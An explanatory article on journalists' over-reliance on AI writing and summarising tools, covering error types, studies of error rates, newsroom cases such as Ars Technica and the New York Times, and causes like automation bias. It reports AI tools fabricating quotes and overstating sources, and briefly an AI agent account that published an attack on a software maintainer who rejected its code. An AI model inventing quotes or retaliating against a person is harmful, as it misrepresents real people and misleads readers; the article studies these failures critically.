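# Over-reliance on AI writing and editing tools in journalism, and how newsrooms try to prevent it

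## What AI tools do in a newsroom and what kinds of error they make

Journalists use artificial intelligence (AI) tools to transcribe interviews, summarise documents, suggest headlines, draft and correct copy, and check claims. Most tools that write text use a large language model, a program that generates text piece by piece from patterns in the writing it was trained on. The output usually reads well and is often right. Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, or delegating to AI a task that needed human judgement.

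### One story, from interview to publication

Suppose a local reporter is covering a council's plan to close a public swimming pool. She records an interview with the council leader, and software transcribes it. She pastes the transcript of a three-hour council meeting into a chatbot and asks for a summary. She also asks it to find every passage about the pool in a long budget report, and to pull the objecting councillors' words from the meeting transcript. The chatbot can then draft an article from her notes, or rewrite the council's press release in the paper's style. Her editor might ask it for five headlines and a shorter version for the newsletter, and run a grammar check. Finally, someone may ask a tool to check the article's figures against the budget report.

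AI-assisted copy is text for publication in which an AI tool summarised, drafted, rewrote or edited some part, even if the reporter typed most of the sentences.

For *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can*, Cifliku and Heuer (2026) interviewed 21 local journalists in Germany. The journalists used AI for summaries, headlines, proofreading, transcription and translation, and sometimes to find experts in unfamiliar fields. One said that colleagues praise his headlines, which come from ChatGPT. Hardly any used AI to analyse data.

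Human review, often called having a "human in the loop", means that a person checks AI output and can change or reject it before publication. Editorial responsibility is the duty of a named person or publisher to answer for what is published. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required organisations to disclose AI-generated text that they publish on matters of public interest. Ramaa Sharma explains in the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* that the Act exempts text that has gone through human review or editorial control and for which someone holds editorial responsibility.

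### How a language model produces a sentence

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary (a word or a fragment of one) is to come next. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. When the reporter pastes in the council transcript, the probabilities depend on the transcript too, so words that fit it become likelier, which is why a summary is mostly right.

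But no step in that loop compares the finished sentence with the transcript. Council leaders in news stories often call a closure "a difficult decision", so a sentence in which this leader does so can be quite probable, whether or not he used the words. Fabrication, which much of the technical literature calls hallucination, is plausible AI output, such as a quote or a fact, that has no basis in the source.

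Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Hallucinations*, looked at the probabilities themselves. They used entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the candidate tokens:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v)$$

Here $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and high when many tokens are about equally likely. In the three openly available models that could be fully inspected, unsupported sentences arose where entropy was high. The software still picks a token in those places, and readers can't tell from the printed sentence that entropy was high.

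Many newsroom tools add a search step, known as retrieval-augmented generation. The software finds relevant passages in a set of documents, passes them to the model and attaches citations to the answer. The citations let a reporter check a sentence against its source passage much faster, but the sentence can still claim more than the passage supports.

### Five kinds of error

Suppose the council leader in the swimming pool example actually said, "We may have to close the pool in the spring if the county grant falls through. Nobody on this council wants that." The table gives an invented example of each way AI-assisted copy could get this wrong.

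| Error | In the copy | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated quote | "This is the hardest decision of my career," the leader said. | He said nothing of the kind. |
| Paraphrase presented as quotation | "Without the county's money, the pool might have to shut in spring," the leader said. | The meaning is close, but the words inside the quotation marks are not his. |
| Overstated interpretation | The council will close the pool, a sign of its worsening relations with the county. | A possibility has become a decision, and the interview contained nothing about relations with the county. |
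| Omission | The council may close the pool in the spring, the leader said. | The grant, on which everything depends, is missing. |
| Loaded wording | The leader admitted that the council is ready to axe the pool. | "Admitted" implies guilt, and "axe" implies eagerness. |

These kinds of error can overlap. Leaving out an "if" is an omission, but it also makes the claim stronger than the source allows. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citations in AI search tools, uses a five-level scale that places such cases between "supported" and "invented". In these cases, the claim exists in the source, but the answer omits a critical qualifier, reverses the claim's direction, or puts it in a context that changes its meaning.

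AI tools can overstate a story's significance in ways that look like good journalism. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots still struggle with news accuracy, study finds* describes summaries in which chatbots wrote that stories had "reignited debates" or "highlighted tensions" that no human source had mentioned. Reporters often use such phrases, so an editor has little reason to question them.

### How often the errors occur

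In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) ran the test closest to a reporter's own work. They collected 300 documents on the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. They wrote five queries, from the broadest, a request for the dominant arguments for a ban, to the narrowest, a request for the arguments in one court case point by point, with page numbers for the testimony. They ran each query with 10, 100 or all 300 documents.

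Researchers tested three products in July and August 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro took in all the documents at once. NotebookLM, also from Google, retrieved passages and cited them. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, retrieved passages from uploaded files but accepted only 100 files, so it produced 10 answers, while the other two produced 15 each. One of the researchers then reviewed all 40 answers sentence by sentence.

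Twelve of the 40 answers (30%) contained at least one error. The rate was 40% for ChatGPT, 40% for Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. The paper gives the counts as four of ten for Gemini and six of fifteen for ChatGPT, which doesn't match the number of answers each tool gave. The two labels are probably swapped, but the rate is 40% either way. Faulty Gemini answers contained an average of four errors each. The paper rates half of the errors "moderate", meaning clearly false but plausible, and another 14% "alarming". In one alarming case, ChatGPT described the ban as a reciprocal response to Chinese policy, an idea absent from the document it cited.

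The most common problem by far was overstated interpretation. The tools described documents as "written for a general audience" or "intended for legal practitioners" when nothing in the text supported it. They also dropped attribution, for example by stating a senator's opinion from a hearing as a fact about TikTok's dangers. Names and numbers were mostly correct, so a hurried check, which tends to cover only names, dates and figures, would have missed most of the errors.

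Hagar and colleagues' results include several fabricated quotations, so their conclusion that models "don't invent facts; they invent interpretations" is slightly too strong. Made-up quotes are rarer than lost attributions, but a newspaper that prints one has falsely reported what a real person said.

The paper calls its numbers directional, which seems right for a test with one topic, one annotator and 40 answers. NotebookLM did better, with 2 faulty answers out of 15 against 10 out of 25 for the other two products combined, but chance could produce a gap of that size. The pattern of errors is more reliable, because all three tools overstated in the same two ways.

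An editor who checks every sentence of a summary for accuracy can still miss that it leaves out the main point, so omission needs a different kind of test. For Columbia Journalism Review's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025), Hilke Schellmann and her team gave ChatGPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Perplexity Pro the transcripts and minutes of local government meetings in three American places. They ran each of six prompts five times and compared the results with summaries written by people. At about 200 words, every tool except Gemini did better than the human summaries, with more facts and almost no fabrication. At about 500 words, the AI summaries included only about half of the facts in the human ones. ChatGPT-4o kept invented or wrong facts below 1%, but its long summaries still fell short of the human benchmark.

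The evidence on loaded wording is thinner. Wang and colleagues had four models answer questions about 21,727 American political news articles, using only the article in each case. Between 7.8% (GPT-4o-Mini) and 21.3% (DeepSeek 7B) of the sentences in the answers lacked support in the article. A second program sorted the unsupported sentences into left-leaning and right-leaning, and classified 67.5% as left-leaning. Even when the source article leaned right, the figure was 63.2%. If this holds up, the unsupported sentences that models add to political stories tend to lean left. But the program that flagged unsupported sentences is right only about 90% of the time, so its mistakes could account for much of a rate as low as 7.8%. The sorting program was trained on whole articles but used on single sentences. All four models are also small and old by the standards of 2026.

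The age of the models matters for the other tests too, since GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are both more than a year old. Newer figures exist, but for different tasks. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists scores for staying faithful to a supplied document: 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, 69.6% for GPT-5 and 62.1% for Claude 4.5 Opus. These general benchmark scores do not convert into an error rate for news copy. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues put 2,100 questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting to six chatbots for *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. This tests whether a chatbot can find fresh facts, not whether a summary stays within its source. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* describes an international study led by the BBC, in which journalists at 22 public broadcasters judged more than 3,000 answers from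 four consumer assistants. They found that the assistants routinely misrepresented the news, but a reader's question to an assistant differs considerably from a reporter's query to a folder of court filings.

None of these repeats the TikTok exercise with current models. Newer models may well make fewer of these errors, so the 40% figure can't be assumed to apply to the tools on sale today. Testing is difficult partly because newsroom work varies so much. When 23 journalists met to design a benchmark, they named six core uses, from extracting information to fact-checking, and found it hard to generalise any of them into a standard test, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools*.

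### How widely newsrooms use the tools, and why

The best survey of individual journalists is British. For the Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*, which appeared in November 2025, researchers surveyed a broadly representative sample of 1,004 journalists between August and November 2024. In that sample 56% used AI professionally at least once a week, and 16% had never used it for a journalistic task. At least monthly use, by task, ran as follows:

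| Task | Share of UK journalists |
|---|---|
| Transcription or captioning | 49% |
| Translation | 33% |
| Grammar checking or copy-editing | 30% |
| Story research | 22% |
| Parts of articles, such as headlines | 16% |
| Fact-checking, verification or source assessment | 12% |
| First drafts of articles | 10% |

The researchers behind the 56% figure defined AI broadly enough to include rule-based automation, and they based the figure on a list of 31 tasks shown to respondents. A single general question about AI use gave lower numbers. The researchers also suggest that some journalists may not feel comfortable telling colleagues about their AI use. Story research ranked fourth among the tasks for which journalists said they used AI themselves, but only eighth among the uses they had seen at their main outlet.

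Rules were common but patchy. Sixty per cent said their main outlet had a protocol or guideline on at least one AI issue, 44% said it had one on human oversight, and 32% said it offered training.

That fieldwork is now two years old. By March 2026, Ezra Eeman, who leads AI work at the news publishers' association WAN-IFRA, was describing a move from trials of single tools to large-scale deployment (Gupta, *AI at work*, 2026). *Future Newsrooms Study 2026* (Lambertini, MacLeod and colleagues, 2026) has more recent figures, from a survey of 448 newsrooms in 86 countries that the consultancy FT Strategies ran with WAN-IFRA in March and April 2026. Of those that answered the question, 78% used AI in some way for transcription and translation, and typically 21% to 40% used it for other kinds of work. Adoption was slowest in drafting, story ideas and image creation, where readers see the mistakes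 and blame the journalist. Full automation was rare, at 10% for transcription and 4% or less for everything else. The answers came mostly from editors and executives, whom the organisers recruited by email, LinkedIn and direct invitation, so the figures are not an update of the UK survey's.

Newsrooms want the tools mainly to save time. In the 2026 study, 42% named time saved as a measure of success for AI, more than named any other measure. The appeal is clear for a local paper with falling revenue and both a website and a print edition to fill. In Schellmann's test, each long summary took a person three to four hours and a chatbot about a minute. In a 2025 WAN-IFRA survey of more than 100 media leaders, 75% reported better efficiency, but only 9% could point to direct revenue, according to All About Newspapers' *WAN-IFRA’s 6th AI report reveals publishers’ perspective on value equation*.

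The UK survey does not support the usual promise that journalists will spend the time AI saves on interviews and investigations. Frequent AI users were no more satisfied than other journalists with the time they spent on complex and creative work, and the most satisfied group did not use AI at all. Frequent users were also more likely to think that they did low-level tasks too often. One possible reason is that the tools create new chores, such as writing prompts and checking output. Several of the German journalists whom Cifliku and Heuer interviewed complained of this, and one called it an "efficiency trap", in which verifying the output doubles the work. But the UK researchers questioned each journalist only once, so their data cannot show what AI changed. Journalists who already had too much routine work may have been the first to adopt the tools.

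## What counts as over-reliance

A journalist over-relies on an AI tool when two conditions are met. The first is that the output was wrong or the task needed a person's judgement. The second is that the journalist accepted the result without the check that the case called for. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual research definition, which includes only the first condition.

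The second condition separates over-reliance from bad luck. In the swimming pool example, the council leader said that the pool "may have to" close. Suppose a chatbot's summary changes this to "will close", and the reporter prints that. If she had the recording and never played it, she over-relied on the chatbot. If she had no recording but compared the summary with the council's official minutes, which contained the same mistake, she still printed an error, but she had made the check that an editor could reasonably ask of her.

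The amount of checking needed depends on how much harm an error would do and how much effort it takes to find. A false quotation misrepresents a real person, and checking a quotation against a recording takes a minute or two, so a reporter has little excuse not to. A suggested comma needs only a glance, and editors will disagree about many cases in between.

A reporter can over-rely on a chatbot even when its answer is sensible. Suppose she receives an anonymous tip about a council leader and asks a chatbot whether the tip is credible enough to print. She has over-relied on it if she decides based on the answer alone, because the decision depends on things that she can find out and the chatbot can't, such as who sent the tip and why.

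### Four outcomes and two rates

An AI suggestion can be right or wrong, and the journalist can accept or reject it. Suppose a tool offers an editor 100 changes to a week's copy, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong:

| | Editor accepts | Editor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Suggestion is right (80)** | 76: correct acceptance | 4: under-reliance |
| **Suggestion is wrong (20)** | 9: over-reliance | 11: correct rejection |

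Her over-reliance rate is the share of wrong suggestions that she accepted, which is 9 out of 20, or 45%. Under-reliance means rejecting or needlessly redoing correct output, and her under-reliance rate is 4 out of 80, or 5%.

She accepted 85 suggestions out of 100. A manager could read that figure straight from the software's log, and might take it as a sign that she waves everything through. It proves nothing of the kind. Let $c$ be the share of suggestions that are right, $u$ the under-reliance rate and $o$ the over-reliance rate. The share that she accepts is then

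$$a = c(1-u) + (1-c)\,o$$

and many combinations of $u$ and $o$ give the same $a$. With this tool, an editor who accepted 85 suggestions might have taken all 80 right ones and 5 wrong ones, an over-reliance rate of 25%. She might equally have taken 65 right ones and all 20 wrong ones, a rate of 100%. With a better tool that was right 85 times out of 100, she might have made no mistakes at all. Acceptance above the tool's accuracy does prove some over-reliance, since the surplus has to come from the wrong suggestions. But the manager can't make that comparison without first finding out how often the tool is right.

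Warren and colleagues measured all of these quantities in an experiment with 208 people who were not professional fact-checkers. Each person saw eight claims, along with a true-or-false verdict from Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, and chose either to use the verdict or to do more research. The researchers picked the claims so that half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the incorrect ones, or 54.6% overall. By the formula, the overall figure would have been about 72% if the tool had been right 95% of the time and people had used correct and incorrect verdicts at the same rates.

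Both rates probably make the participants' behaviour look worse than it was. The study counts choosing to do more research instead of accepting a correct verdict as under-reliance, though a fact-checker might call it prudent. 64% of the participants opened both supporting documents for every claim, so some of those who accepted a wrong verdict had checked it and misjudged the evidence. Experimenters usually count every accepted error as over-reliance, whether or not the person checked it.

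### Trust, automation bias and complacency

Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on a tool, while reliance is what a person does with its output. The two often don't match in a newsroom. A reporter who thinks chatbots are unreliable can still paste in a chatbot's summary because the deadline is ten minutes away, and another who admires the tool can check every line.

In the fact-checking experiment, people who said they trusted the system more also followed its advice more often. The correlation was moderate (0.425), with trust accounting for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. The paper also reports negative correlations within each of the three experimental groups. These can hardly be right, since the researchers assigned people to groups at random and the groups did not differ in trust. They probably belong to the paper's next analysis, in which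 people with more trust used the evidence less. Either way, a survey of how much journalists trust AI can't show how often they over-rely on it.

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence for it warrants. The reporter shows this bias if she plays the recording, hears "may have to", sees "will" in the AI summary and decides that she must have misheard. Complacency is a failure to monitor a machine that seems to be working well. She is complacent if she has stopped playing the recordings after six months of accurate summaries. Persuading her to play the recording would fix the complacency but not the automation bias, because in the first example she had already listened to it.

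A complacent reporter over-relies on an AI tool only when the tool gets something wrong. Until then, her copy is identical to a careful colleague's, so neither she nor her editor has reason to notice her complacency.

### False quotes at Ars Technica and the New York Times

On Friday 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published a story about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib. Shambaugh had turned down a code change from an account he identified as an AI agent, and the account had then published a post attacking him. The Ars story cited his blog and quoted him as saying that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". That sentence is not on his blog, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, and Shambaugh said he had never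 spoken to Ars Technica.

Benj Edwards, the senior AI reporter who co-wrote the story, explained what had happened in a statement reproduced in Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI*. He had COVID, had missed Monday and Tuesday, and was working from bed on Friday with a fever and very little sleep. He wanted to add material from Shambaugh's new blog post to the previous day's draft, so he tried an experimental tool, built on Anthropic's Claude Code, meant to extract passages word for word for his outline. The tool's content policy blocked the post because it described harassment. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why the tool had rejected it.

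At some point in that exchange he ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words, which went into his outline notes as a quotation. He did not check the quotes against the blog before moving them into the draft. His co-author, Kyle Orland, trusted him to have quoted accurately.

Shambaugh and the site's readers soon noticed. 404 Media says the article came down the same Friday, while TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* says it was removed two days later. The editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, published an apology on Sunday 15 February, noting that the site had covered the risks of over-reliance on AI for years. Harrison Dupré confirmed in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that Edwards had lost his job by the end of the month.

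Both conditions clearly hold. The quotes were wrong, and they were easy to check, since Aftermath points out that the blog post was only a couple of pages long. It is less obvious when Edwards "accepted" the output. By his own account, which is the only detailed one, he never asked ChatGPT for quotations and never decided to trust any. Once the text was in his notes, it was no longer labeled as ChatGPT's, and by the time he was writing, it looked like something he had copied from the blog. He also knew far more than most reporters about how language models fail, so fever and haste are better explanations than trust in the tool.

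Ars Technica already had a rule against publishing AI-generated material, except as a labelled demonstration. *AI in journalism*, a running list of AI mistakes in the trade publication Press Gazette, reports that the site has since barred reporters from using AI tools to extract or summarise material that they then attribute to a named source (Tobitt, 2026).

Two months later the New York Times made much the same mistake. On 14 April 2026 it published a story about Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, securing a majority government. The story quoted Pierre Poilievre, the opposition leader, as saying that "If these turncoats have any shred of integrity left", they should resign that night and fight a by-election, referring to members of parliament who had switched parties. A spokesperson for the paper told Cyca (2026, *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*)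 that the reporter had used AI to find Poilievre's latest public remarks. The tool returned links to a video of a speech, along with what looked like transcribed quotes. Poilievre never said the words the paper printed, which were the tool's summary of his views.

A reader named Iris asked about the line on Bluesky the next day, saying she couldn't find it in Poilievre's March speeches. The paper corrected the story on 1 May. The spokesperson said the delay was because the reporter, the paper's Canada bureau chief, did not use Bluesky regularly.

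The correction changed the meaning of the quote as well as its wording. In the speech that the Times now quotes, Poilievre said that constituents should be able to petition to remove a member who changes sides. Proposing a new rule is much milder than demanding that particular people resign that night. This was over-reliance too, because the reporter had been given a link to the video along with the false quote and could have checked it. Summaries were also the source of false quotes published by Peter Vandermeersch, a former newspaper executive. Columbia Journalism Review reported that 15 of the 53 posts in his newsletter had quotes that were AI-generated or otherwise fabricated.

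Cyca argues that newsrooms should treat such errors as seriously as any other fabrication, and compares the Poilievre quote with the work of Jayson Blair, who left the Times in 2003 after inventing details in his reporting. The harm is similar, since readers believe someone said something he did not. But Blair knew he was making things up, and nothing suggests that the bureau chief did. Over-reliance is a kind of negligence, which can still be serious enough for someone to lose a job over it. Cyca's complaint about unequal treatment is harder to answer. The Times had dropped a freelance reviewer in March over text that an AI tool copied from the Guardian, and she contrasts that with its handling of the bureau chief's error. Columbia Journalism Review reports that after the Poilievre correction, the paper emailed its freelancers to remind them of its AI rules, although a staff member had made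 the mistake.

### Broken rules without a shown error

In June 2024 the Australian news site Crikey announced a ban on AI-generated news, which it called "unhuman slop" (University of Technology Sydney, 2024). In March 2026 it removed an article by Jo Tarnawsky, a former chief of staff to Australia's deputy prime minister, and three earlier pieces in the same series. Toby Walsh, an AI professor, had complained on LinkedIn that AI wrote much of the latest one. Tarnawsky said she had used ChatGPT only to proofread, "sense check", and suggest subheadings and some better phrasings. Crikey's editor-in-chief, Sophie Black, said the site's guidelines prohibited this, but admitted that Crikey had not sent Tarnawsky the guidelines before she filed.

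Nobody reported a factual error in the four articles. If Tarnawsky's account is accurate, she used ChatGPT for the sort of copy-editing that many British journalists also use AI for. She broke a rule that she may not have seen, but that is not over-reliance. If Walsh is right that AI wrote much of the text, the case is closer to over-reliance, but one would still have to show that the text was wrong or that she had left the thinking to AI as well as the writing. Another Australian title, The Saturday Paper, kept one of her articles online and added a note that she had made limited use of ChatGPT for research and as a thesaurus.

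Two newspapers responded differently to the use of AI in opinion pieces they published in August 2026. The Financial Times found that Ricardo Hausmann, a Harvard professor, had used AI to condense a longer draft of his column on US tariffs. It added a note at the top of the column disclosing this and stating that its code prohibits using AI in the writing process. Less than two weeks later, the investor Stanley Druckenmiller said that "of course" he had used AI on his Wall Street Journal article, which attacked the US Treasury secretary's plan to buy back bonds. The Journal's opinion editor, Paul Gigot, defended him. According to Axios' *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* (2026), the question for Gigot was whether the piece "reflects an author's original argument" and whether the author has the standing to make it. Gigot runs only the opinion pages, and the newsroom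 has its own AI policy.

Hausmann broke a rule, but Druckenmiller apparently didn't, because the Journal has published no AI guidelines for outside contributors. The cases are otherwise alike, and if anything Druckenmiller used AI more heavily. Tobitt reports that Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text came from AI, rated Druckenmiller's article 100% AI and Hausmann's 79%. Druckenmiller denied that AI wrote the whole article and said he had rejected some of its suggestions.

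Whether either man over-relied on AI depends on what he delegated to it. Using AI to write an opinion piece is more like hiring a ghostwriter than using a calculator, Druckenmiller's comparison, because a calculation has one right answer, while a sentence can commit its author to something he doesn't believe. An author who supplies the argument, reads the result closely and removes what he disagrees with is still using his own judgement where it is needed. Condensing a draft with AI is risky because the author doesn't decide which qualifications to drop, but Hausmann could have caught a bad cut by checking the shorter version against his draft. Nobody has shown that he didn't, or that AI introduced an error into either piece. Gigot's test is therefore a fair one for delegation, but it doesn't guard against false facts, because an author can sincerely believe an argument that rests on an invented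 figure.

### An invented freelancer

"Margaux Blanchard" sold stories to Wired, Business Insider and several other publications. Jacob Furedi, editor of the magazine Dispatch, received a pitch from her about people who work with dead bodies in a place called Gravemont. Press Gazette's *Wired and Business Insider remove AI written freelance articles* reports that he thought the pitch sounded like ChatGPT and could find nothing about Gravemont online. He alerted Press Gazette, whose reporters could not trace most of the people named in Blanchard's published stories. Wired had already removed its story, which ran in May 2025, after an odd request about payment. Wired concluded that AI had fabricated the story, and admitted publishing it without a proper fact-check or a senior editor's review. A wider search led Business Insider to remove 38 essays in all.

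Wired's editors did not over-rely on AI in the Blanchard case, although they literally meet both conditions, having accepted AI output that was wrong and skipped the check that a first-time contributor called for. They thought they were dealing with a reporter, and relying on a tool means knowing, or at least having good reason to suspect, that one is using it. The case therefore belongs under deception of the newsroom. By the same reasoning, Orland at Ars Technica, who trusted a colleague, did not over-rely on AI either. The distinction also affects the remedy, since a rule about how staff use chatbots would not have stopped Blanchard, but a video call might have.

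### Why a list of scandals cannot give a rate

All six cases appear on Press Gazette's list, which grew from 12 entries in April 2026 to 33 in mid-October, partly because Tobitt added six older cases missing from the April version, including one at Ars Technica and four from 2025. She describes the list as a round-up of the main cases and asks readers to send in any she has missed.

An over-reliance rate is the number of wrong outputs that journalists accepted divided by the number they received. The list contains only a few of the accepted ones, which somebody noticed in articles. It can't contain the false quotes that reporters caught and deleted, since those never reach a reader. It also doesn't give the number of AI-assisted articles that newsrooms published over the same period. If the list doubles again next year, the reason may be that journalists are more careless, that they use AI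 more, that readers are more suspicious, or that detectors are more common.

The kinds of error that get noticed are also unusual. Supporters of a misquoted politician look up his speeches, and Marie Claire Australia revealed its use of a chatbot by leaving the chatbot's comment about its own wording in an article. The overstated interpretations and missing attributions that Hagar and colleagues found seldom cause a scandal, because no one person can point to the sentence and say it is false.

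The entries also cover problems other than over-reliance, including fake experts, impostors, a doctored photograph of Thai police and a byline added to the wrong story. The Marie Claire article broke no rule, according to its publisher.

In January 2023 the technology site CNET audited all 77 stories it had written with an in-house AI tool and corrected 41 of them, or 53%. That figure is not a rate of over-reliance, because some of the corrections were for minor faults such as incomplete company names, and the audit left out mistakes that editors had fixed before publication.

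Researchers can do better by starting from a whole set of articles. Albergotti (2026), in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, ran a month of guest columns from the Journal, the New York Times and the Washington Post through Pangram, an AI detector. It labelled 10 of 310 as at least 80% AI, and another 40 as partly AI. These figures estimate how many contributors use AI, and they depend on the detector's accuracy. Its maker claims almost no false positives, but some writers dispute its results. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2026) comes closer to measuring errors. Its audit found that AI-generated articles were 8.2 times more likely than human-written news to contain hallucinated claims. But the audit covered only published articles, so it could not count the false claims that journalists had caught and removed.

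## Why journalists accept fluent but wrong text

A reporter who has the recording and doesn't play it presumably thinks the AI summary is good enough. Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026) propose several reasons why she might think so in *FAccT-Checked*, a narrative review that bases its argument on about 209 sources and includes no tests of its own. They argue that editorial authority, the power to decide what gets published, gradually shifts from journalists to language models without anyone choosing this.

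Five of the proposed causes could explain why wrong text gets into print: automation bias, a belief that machines are objective, text that imitates the house style, a tendency to stick with the first draft, and deadline pressure. Experiments by other researchers bear on automation bias and time pressure, and a field study offers some evidence on first drafts. The other two causes are still mostly theoretical.

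### Automation bias

Sorrentino and colleagues argue that automation bias grows stronger at work when the output is confident, coherent and in line with professional norms. In their working paper *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured how far people follow a confident wrong answer. They ran three main experiments and a small online replication, with 1,372 participants in all. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

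Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people immediately think it costs 10 cents, which would bring the total to $1.20.

Some participants also had a chat window running GPT-4o, which they could ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation either way.

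In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, participants without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Those who had it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. These figures include the questions on which people never opened the chat, which was nearly half of them. If the chatbot made no difference on those questions, the loss on the others was about

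$$\frac{45.8 - 31.5}{0.528} \approx 27$$

percentage points, where 0.528 is the share of wrong-answer questions on which people opened the chat. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites earlier research with a similar result, in which people who accepted wrong AI suggestions often did worse than people working alone.

Access to the chatbot also raised participants' average confidence in their answers from 65.3 to 77.0 out of 100, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

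In the paper, people who opened the chat followed 79.8% of its wrong answers. This figure exaggerates how much they deferred to the chat, because the planted errors were the same ones that people make unaided. Someone who had already thought of 10 cents, saw the same answer in the chat and submitted it counts as a follower, though she would have been wrong anyway. The fall in accuracy is a better measure because it excludes such cases.

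The planted errors resemble newsroom errors in one way, since both often match what the reader already expects. A reporter who assumes that the council leader called the closure "a difficult decision" will not be surprised to find those words in a summary.

### The belief that machines are objective

People may also treat a text as neutral just because a computer produced it, a habit psychologists call the machine heuristic. Sorrentino and colleagues think this habit is especially strong in journalism, where objectivity is a professional ideal and software can seem objective.

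Shaw and Nave's results don't show whether people accept wrong answers more readily from a chatbot than from a person, because no participants received the same wrong answers from a person. Participants may have followed the chatbot because its answers sounded confident, or because chatbots are usually right about such things. A proper test would show journalists the same faulty text, labelled either as a colleague's work or as a machine's.

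Shaw and Nave cite earlier research showing that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's in structured tasks, but tend to stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. The machine heuristic also does not explain the Ars Technica case well, because Benj Edwards knew how often chatbots get things wrong.

### An answer in place of "I don't know"

A reporter who isn't sure of a fact can leave it out or write that she could not confirm it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to hold back in this way. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details seldom mentioned in online text so that the model, Step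 3.5 Flash, would nearly always be wrong. Participants could leave any question blank or write "I don't know".

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The live model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. This time the figures were 44% and 3%.

The other three experiments also tested payment. Some participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. They were told this rule once at the start of the third experiment, and with every question in the fourth. In the fifth, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

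| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so some must have given up a correct answer they knew or would have guessed. They were also far more confident. In the third experiment, the only one to measure confidence, the unpaid participants' average rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

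Marcoccia and colleagues argue that copying the tool's answers can't be sensible delegation, because the tool was almost always wrong. But the participants had little way of knowing that. If chatbots had mostly been right in their everyday experience, copying the answer was a reasonable bet. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested advice that is usually correct.

Reporters often can't tell from reading a quotation that it is fabricated, because it looks just like a real one, as the false Poilievre quote in the New York Times did.

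### Text that looks already edited

In a newsroom, copy that follows the house style has usually been through an editor. But a language model given the right instructions or examples can produce a first draft that reads like a particular newspaper, complete with "according to sources" and the most newsworthy fact at the top. Sorrentino and colleagues argue that journalists then assume the draft also meets the standards that normally go with the style. They don't consider this irrational, because in human writing, the style is a fairly good sign that someone has checked the text.

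According to the review, the way companies train the models makes the problem worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the company adjusts the model to produce more of what the raters liked. The raters often work outside newsrooms, and the review argues that the process rewards plausible-sounding text more than it instils professional values.

This would help explain why editors miss overstated interpretations, but it is still theory. Neither Shaw and Nave nor Marcoccia and colleagues varied the style of the wrong answers. A newsroom could easily test the idea by planting the same errors in a polished draft and in rough notes, then counting how many its editors catch in each.

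### The pull of a first draft

Suppose a chatbot drafts the swimming pool story around the council's worsening relations with the county. The reporter can correct every figure and still publish a story about a quarrel that nobody mentioned. To fix the angle, she would have to discard the draft. Sorrentino and colleagues cite research suggesting that rejecting or heavily revising AI text often takes more effort than writing from scratch, so the draft's framing tends to survive. They also cite studies in which experts, including journalists, came up with fewer new insights when software gave them suggestions at the start.

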